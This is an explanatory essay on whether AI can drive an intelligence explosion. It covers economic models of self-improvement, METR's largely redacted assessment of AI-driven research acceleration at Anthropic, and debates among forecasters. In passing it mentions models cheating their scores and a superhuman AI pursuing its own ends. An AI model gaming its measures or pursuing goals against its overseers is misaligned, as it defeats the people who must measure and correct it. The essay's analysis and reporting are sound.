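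A recent experiment gives the sceptics some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People's returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1 percent of extra speed cost about $2,500 in labour.

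This shows that a given agent can run out of ideas, but it doesn't fully support the sceptics' case. In an intelligence explosion, a better agent would take over when the old one got stuck. Continued progress would depend on each new agent finding enough ideas that its predecessor could not. METR's test did not measure this, because it did not follow agents through successive generations.

### The argument from chess

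Some sceptics doubt that better inputs bring proportionately better AI. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy noted that chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor. By the post's calculation, if the speed of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, growth would be barely faster than linear.

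Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

As Ord points out, the straight line reflects the logarithmic scale of chess ratings. But changing the scale doesn't show that machine design is any easier than the Princeton post suggested. Chess ratings don't measure how much faster a better AI would do AI research, and that speedup determines whether self-improvement runs away.

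The choice of scale matters less for a true singularity than for other kinds of growth. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, but if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Ord adds that some measures could become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. When a system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100 percent.

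### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a company with a fixed stock of chips could have a million AI researchers waiting to use them. Thorstad makes the general point that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

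*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily companies can use more of one input in place of another. If it is above 1, research labour and computing power are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips soon stops helping.

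If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that research not get harder too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that progress would run away even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if labour and compute are complements, software alone probably can't produce an explosion.

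They estimated the elasticity from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024. Across 27 yearly observations, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. An elasticity of 2.58 means that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. The price of a single calculation had fallen steeply, but the leading models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Even so, the companies' spending had shifted from salaries to computing. When people spend a growing share of their money on something whose relative price is rising, they usually can't do without it. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is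 impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The opposite answers come from data on the same companies in the same years, so we can't choose between them until we know how large an experiment has to be to be useful. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and experiments took the other 90 percent. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but both results could be distorted if the true ratio changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change could make their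 second result badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

AI could also ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. This ability could affect Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion only if it kept improving.

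However, small tests may be a poor guide to some of the most valuable ideas. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that better algorithms had improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest models but only 1.5 times in small ones. If improvements help only in ever larger models, progress would stall once a company stopped adding chips. But researchers may have looked for ideas that suited large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ideas and find them.

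### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues connect the model to measurable quantities. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The researchers measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another, and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the whole loop. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

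The total has three parts:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and the research effort spent on improving it have both tripled each year, so they set *r*, the returns to research, at 1. With that value, an AI that is three times as efficient has to triple the research effort to keep progress from slowing.

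They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points, so research effort has to triple for every 7 points, or grow by about 15 percent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

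The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop's total strength is a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have needed to rise almost twelvefold. The technology writer Ramez Naam also thinks that today's loop is too weak.

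The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their own gains. The survey also covered only the staff's productivity, but research depends on chips too. If people account for a third of the research effort, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, quadrupling their productivity raises the total by only about 60 percent, and the gain per point falls to about 3 percent.

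The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a more recent estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point. The loop would then sustain itself if the 9 percent estimate were right, but not if the 3 percent estimate were. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, which would make *r* smaller. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

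Most of these combinations put the loop below the threshold, but not far below it. The effect of each point also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the effect of the next few points.

Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Acceleration would then stop until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with work such as designing new kinds of models.

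For the same reason, AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and AI research but much more slowly at messier jobs. Someone who judged the loop by its effects on the wider economy might miss it.

More capable AI can also strengthen the loop by bringing in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add the effects of this spending to those of better algorithms, so the total could exceed 1 even if better software alone were not enough. An AI company can benefit from this long before the economy grows noticeably faster. But this route depends on factories, power stations and investors, and would give outsiders more time to respond than the software loop.

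### Why a true singularity needs ever-shorter generations

In all these models, self-improvement is continuous, but in practice a company has to build and train one AI system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

He compares the loop to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a continuous model works well, but in AI the steps may last months or years.

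Suppose each generation takes six months, and capability starts at 2 and squares itself every time. It goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than 4 billion within two and a half years. Capability grows faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a limited number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

An infinite result requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If successive generations take 6 months, 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by the number of the generation), a hundred generations take about two and a half years, but the total still grows without limit. If the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into one year.

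Ord proves that a singularity occurs in his model exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability do not. Gaining a single unit of capability each generation is enough, and so are shrinking gains if their sum has no upper limit. But even huge gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly to have a finite total.

This makes a singularity much harder to reach than the basic model suggests. With an *r* of 2, the twentieth doubling in the earlier table takes about six hours. To match that pace, companies would have to train new systems in hours or make each one many times as efficient as the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools that surround a model, but such changes are only a small part of what makes AI better. Improving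 the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Between exponential growth and a singularity lies the class of growth that Ord thinks modellers have neglected, which outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. The simplest equation for it is:

speed of growth = *A* × log *A*

Here *A* is capability, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to its logarithm, so squaring *A* doubles the growth rate. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the group grew, because they could use one another's discoveries. Kurzweil preferred this equation to those with a singularity, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

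In continuous models, this class occupies only a narrow gap between exponential growth and a singularity. If a model includes a minimum generation time, all growth faster than exponential belongs to this class. Ord gives the example of an AI whose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. In many economists' models, this would be the start of a hyperbola, like von Foerster's curve for world population. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would increase about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite.

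Ord sketches what a real explosion might look like. Progress starts out exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, AI generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. Only the period of shrinking generation times is faster than exponential, and extending that part of the curve would wrongly predict infinite progress in a finite time.

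Returns to research measured over a few years therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the curve. A value of *r* above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but Ord wants people to track generation times as well. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report these times, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

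## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The models of self-improvement depend on figures that people outside AI companies rarely see. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, the group that ran the NanoGPT test, examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main cause. If so, the feedback loop is already making a large difference at one company. But a loop can double the pace of progress without causing an intelligence explosion, so people who accept the finding still disagree about what comes next.

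### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered both public and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

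The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

The estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the acceleration an illusion, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

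Progress on the public index had already sped up in the spring of 2024, so METR was mostly comparing a fast period with a faster one. But it warned that Anthropic's earlier rate might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule out that reading. Adding the newest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

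METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the increase is simply split in that proportion, other causes would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level, and AI would have raised it the rest of the way to 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors besides AI had probably contributed to the first signs of acceleration in late 2025.

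AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", or hints that such contributions might come soon. So far, then, most of the gain has come from people working faster with AI, which is an earlier stage of the loop than the one Good described.

### What Anthropic redacted

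Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR said Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence.

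Despite the redactions, readers can see the benchmark estimate and how much it varies under different assumptions, but not why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. They also can't check the finding, which Lorica considers significant, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Those two claims matter most for predicting whether self-improvement will run away, and the public has to trust METR's judgement on both. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

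There are some reasons for that trust. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

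Halfway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, which could affect the 80 percent figure. Moving chips from safety to capabilities research could also speed up progress, whether or not AI did any of the research.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version sets two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

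In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

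METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

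With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below two. It might also be higher if measured against unassisted progress, because AI was already helping with some research by the end of METR's comparison period in October 2025. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy is twice the *fastest* sustained rate, which is harder to reach than twice an average.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

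Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and researchers find better algorithms. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, so faster algorithmic progress has to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, but she widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

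AI research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas. Doubling labour without adding compute then raises output by only 41 percent. Doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the speedup in labour has to be between 4 and 9 times.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers face harder problems than they otherwise would have, and they need more help to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that the current speedup is about ten times, though she says it could plausibly be much more or less.

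The table shows how much this depends on METR's starting figure. It applies the first two steps to several of METR's estimates, assuming that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration. The last column gives labour only a third of the weight in research, a share Cunningham and colleagues also considered.

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour speedup, equal weights | Labour speedup, one-third weight |
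|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 4.6 times | 21 times | 97 times |

The choice of formula also matters. Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, the dividing line in Whitfill and Wu's study of compute bottlenecks. If the elasticity were one half, with the same equal weights, extra labour could at most double algorithmic progress, and Cotra's first step usually requires more than a doubling. So if AI labour has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, a severe shortage of compute for experiments becomes less likely, unless AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment.

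### Evidence about the researchers

Cotra's tenfold figure refers to speed, something like a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many people wouldn't be equivalent, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times the work of one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means that AI is as valuable to a company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI.

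Cotra says her figure roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models give them about a twelvefold gain. Such reports have a poor record. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from the Mythos model, Redwood Research judged a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

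METR (2026) also surveyed AI users, and the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. The same people gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times for how much more *valuable* their work had become. Anthropic's staff have stronger models and more computing power than most users, so they may well gain more, but the gap between speed and value probably affects their answers too.

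Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic found that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Kwa (2026) fed the figure into several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

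Controlled experiments would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower. When it tried again with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The people who benefit most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't say reliably how long each task had taken.

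None of this evidence comes close to establishing a tenfold gain by itself. A two- to fivefold gain would fit most of it, as well as METR's estimate of 1.4 for the overall pace.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more as it improves. If they can now do a year's work in a month, better models should let them do it in even less time, and the faster research should produce still better models. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

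If AI progress stayed at double its old pace, the next twelve months would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace then doubled again every six months, they would bring about 4.3 years, and if it doubled every three months, almost 11. Superintelligence within a year therefore requires several more doublings in quick succession, unless it is only a few years away at the old rate.

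Cotra's third step explains why those doublings might not come. If researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace, AI's contribution could grow from tenfold to twentyfold without increasing the pace. Progress accelerates only if AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. This is the condition on *r* that determines whether self-improvement runs away.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

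Ramez Naam, a writer known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power and batteries, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the threshold is a strength of 1, his estimate puts the loop's current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, which accounts for chips' role in research, is also just under 0.2.

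Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues used, for example, research effort had been tripling every year while the public index rose at a steady pace. Each point on the index therefore took more effort than the last, and a company that stopped increasing its effort would have fallen behind the trend. Naam concludes that companies may need better AI just to maintain the pace. On this view, AI labour could increase enormously without speeding up progress.

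He also thinks that impressive AI statistics translate into much smaller gains in practice, and he cites OpenAI's data as a sign that the loop is weak. Some of OpenAI's figures do show that use can grow much faster than results. AI coding's share of the company's research computing rose a hundredfold, but the best public score in June 2026 was still almost exactly on its old trend.

When Naam published his essay in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, which was a reasonable reading of the public scores. METR's report came out six weeks later and relied partly on models he had no way of seeing. It is direct evidence that progress had sped up, at least at Anthropic, though it doesn't show that progress is running away.

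The report also bears on his estimate of the loop's strength. If the strength is one half, any push to progress improves AI enough to add half as much progress again. That gain leads to a further quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of twice the original push. The pace of progress therefore eventually doubles and stays at that level. With a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, the pace would rise by only 11 to 25 percent.

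A pace of 1.9 times the old one implies a loop strength of about 0.47, roughly half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. The all-developer figure of 1.4 implies 0.29, and the lowest estimate of 1.1 implies 0.09, even weaker than Naam supposed. These calculations assume that AI caused the whole acceleration, that the loop's strength is constant and that its full effect has already appeared. If each new model strengthens the loop, estimates based on the current pace are too low.

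METR's main estimate therefore suggests that Naam underestimates the loop's strength by a factor of two or more, but it doesn't overturn his conclusion for now, because 0.47 is still below 1. It also doesn't address his argument about resources. If spending on chips and power stopped growing exponentially, progress would slow, and a loop with a strength of one half would double that slower pace.

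Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. He also calls for better data, and METR's assessment supplied some.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI research is about to see a burst of results like the recent one in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

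He points out how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

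He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, so a machine that settles thousands of minor conjectures may add little that they value. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, so it would be very happy with a machine that found thousands of small improvements, even if nobody understood why they worked.

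Patel's main historical example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, since they already knew that its central mechanism, attention, was useful. A persistent AI that knew the whole literature might have put the pieces together sooner. But in 2015 nobody knew which of the many available pieces belonged together, so an AI would have had to test a great many combinations that led nowhere.

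Patel also cites signs that AI is taking over more of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, but not how much faster their research is going.

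In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says he has long argued that it is less useful because it learns poorly on the job. But he thinks that if AI became good only at AI research, it could still produce successors that were better at everything else. He imagines a single year with as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

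Cindy Wu argues that to improve AI automatically, someone first has to turn a vague goal, such as good judgement, into a score that a model can't cheat. She considers this most of the work and thinks Patel skipped over it by assuming that AI would produce the necessary data.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. During the first stage of training, researchers check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and as models have improved on that test, they have also improved in general. Researchers could also measure how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that discoveries in one area tend to carry over to others. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for images.

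Patel paid for a study of what improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering existing text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other subjects. If AI can take over their work, it can take over much of the work on data too.

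That answers Wu for the first stage of training, but less fully for the long, messy tasks where AI is weakest. Filtering text does not produce a score for good management or for a well-chosen research question. The video games and mathematical problems Patel mentions may be useful substitutes, or models may excel at them and improve much less at the real tasks.

Patel's comparison also leaves out the computing needed to test each attempt, which can be far greater in AI research than in mathematics even if both are equally easy to score. A computer can check a finished proof with very little computation. To learn whether a new training method works, a company has to train a model with it, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck supports Patel here, but Anthropic redacted the details that would show how strongly.

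### One speed-up or a compounding one?

Naam and Cotra could both accept that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. They disagree about whether AI gave it a single boost or will keep boosting it by larger and larger amounts. The two look alike at first, because a compounding process also begins with one modest acceleration.

AI progress does sometimes get a one-time boost. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, grew about threefold a year before 2024 and later about tenfold a year. The essay attributes the change to reinforcement learning and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Companies could quickly raise reinforcement learning's share of their compute while that share was small, but once it is large, the compute spent on reinforcement learning can only grow about as fast as their total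 compute.

AI assistance could follow the same course. If it mostly speeds up programming, the benefit will level off when programming takes up hardly any of a researcher's time. Anthropic's research would then stay faster than before but stop accelerating, unless AI also began to choose experiments and interpret results.

We can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to roughly estimate how long it would take to tell the possibilities apart. The table starts from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026. In the first column of scores, growth returns to the old trend of 14 points a year. In the second, it continues at twice that pace, 28 points a year. In the third, it starts at 28 points a year and rises steadily to 56 by the end of the year.

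| Time from November 2026 | Old pace returns | Doubled pace continues | Pace doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 177.5 | 181.0 | 181.6 |
| 6 months | 181.0 | 188.0 | 190.7 |
| 9 months | 184.5 | 195.0 | 201.5 |
| 12 months | 188.0 | 202.0 | 214.4 |

After three months, the last two columns differ by less than a point. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend, so one unusually good model could easily hide a difference that small. The columns differ by more than six points only after about nine months. A return to the old pace would be visible sooner.

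Other measurements could help before then. If the loop is compounding, each generation of models should take less time to develop than the last, and METR's figure for Anthropic should climb well past 2. After a single boost, that figure should stay near 2 or fall. Even then, the figure for all developers might rise from 1.4 as other companies adopted the same methods, so a rise in it would be weaker evidence of compounding.

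Comparing the pace of progress with AI's share of the work would be most informative. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If Claude's share rose that far while the pace stayed at twice its old level, that would strongly support Naam's view, because an enormous increase in AI labour would only have kept up with the increasing difficulty of the research. If the pace instead rose along with the share, Cotra's extrapolation would look much less naive.

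The comparison could mislead if companies deliberately hold back, because scores could then rise more slowly even if the loop were strong. Chan and Huamani report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. METR would therefore need to record how much labour and compute companies put into research, as well as what they achieved.

The tests are another difficulty. METR noted that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, which means models already answer most of the questions correctly. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Unless evaluators can write harder tests fast enough, scores might flatten in 2027 only because models already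 answer nearly every question correctly, even if their abilities are still improving.

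## How well can its timing and course be forecast?

Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do. In the same essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. These claims are compatible because predicting when such minds will arrive doesn't require predicting what they will do afterward. But even the timing has been hard to forecast. Early forecasters expected superintelligence far too soon, while most recent ones have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

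### What a weaker mind can predict

*Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which Vinge's argument holds for chess moves. Anyone who could reliably predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them.

The standard reply is that a weaker player can still predict who will win. Chess ratings even supply the odds. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player can expect to score this share of the points:

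1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91 percent, and a player with an 800-point lead has one of 99 percent. A wider gap makes the result easier to predict, even though it makes the moves harder to predict.

This works because the forecaster knows the rules of chess and that both players want to win, and has ratings from earlier games. People might have no equivalent knowledge about a superhuman AI. The same essay compares our position with that of chimps, which can't understand what humans can do. A chimp couldn't bet on the winner of a chess match, because it doesn't know there is a game. Even someone who was sure that a superhuman AI would get what it wanted couldn't describe the result without knowing what that was.

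Some features of an explosion can be forecast without predicting what a smarter AI would do. The time it takes to train new systems and build factories limits the speed of the early stages, however clever the AI is. The run-up can also be forecast by ordinary methods, because the first AI systems to take over AI research may be no better at it than the people they replace. Vinge's argument applies most strongly to the later stages, and to questions such as which discoveries would come first or what the machines would do with them.

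### Dates that have come and gone

Vinge gave specific years for his forecast because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Ultraintelligent machine in 1978 | Did not happen |
| Good | 1965 | More likely than not before 2001 | Did not happen |
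| Solomonoff | 1985 | Infinite progress some years after machines match human researchers | The countdown has not clearly begun |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 passed without it |
| Vinge | 1993 | Not before 2005 or after 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |

Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was wrong, as any such forecast must be if the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose a hundred people each guess a different year from 1950 to 2049, and the event comes in 2040. At the end of 2025, all 76 guesses whose dates had passed would be wrong, although one of the other 24 would be right.

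The missed forecasts show that an expert's hunch about a distant date is very unreliable, but not that the predicted event won't happen. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

Recent forecasts are easier to judge than Good's because they include predictions about test scores, revenue and other quantities that people can check long before the final date.

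### Recent forecasters have mostly been too cautious

Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, drawing on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions. In a tournament the institute held in 2022, people with outstanding forecasting records gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

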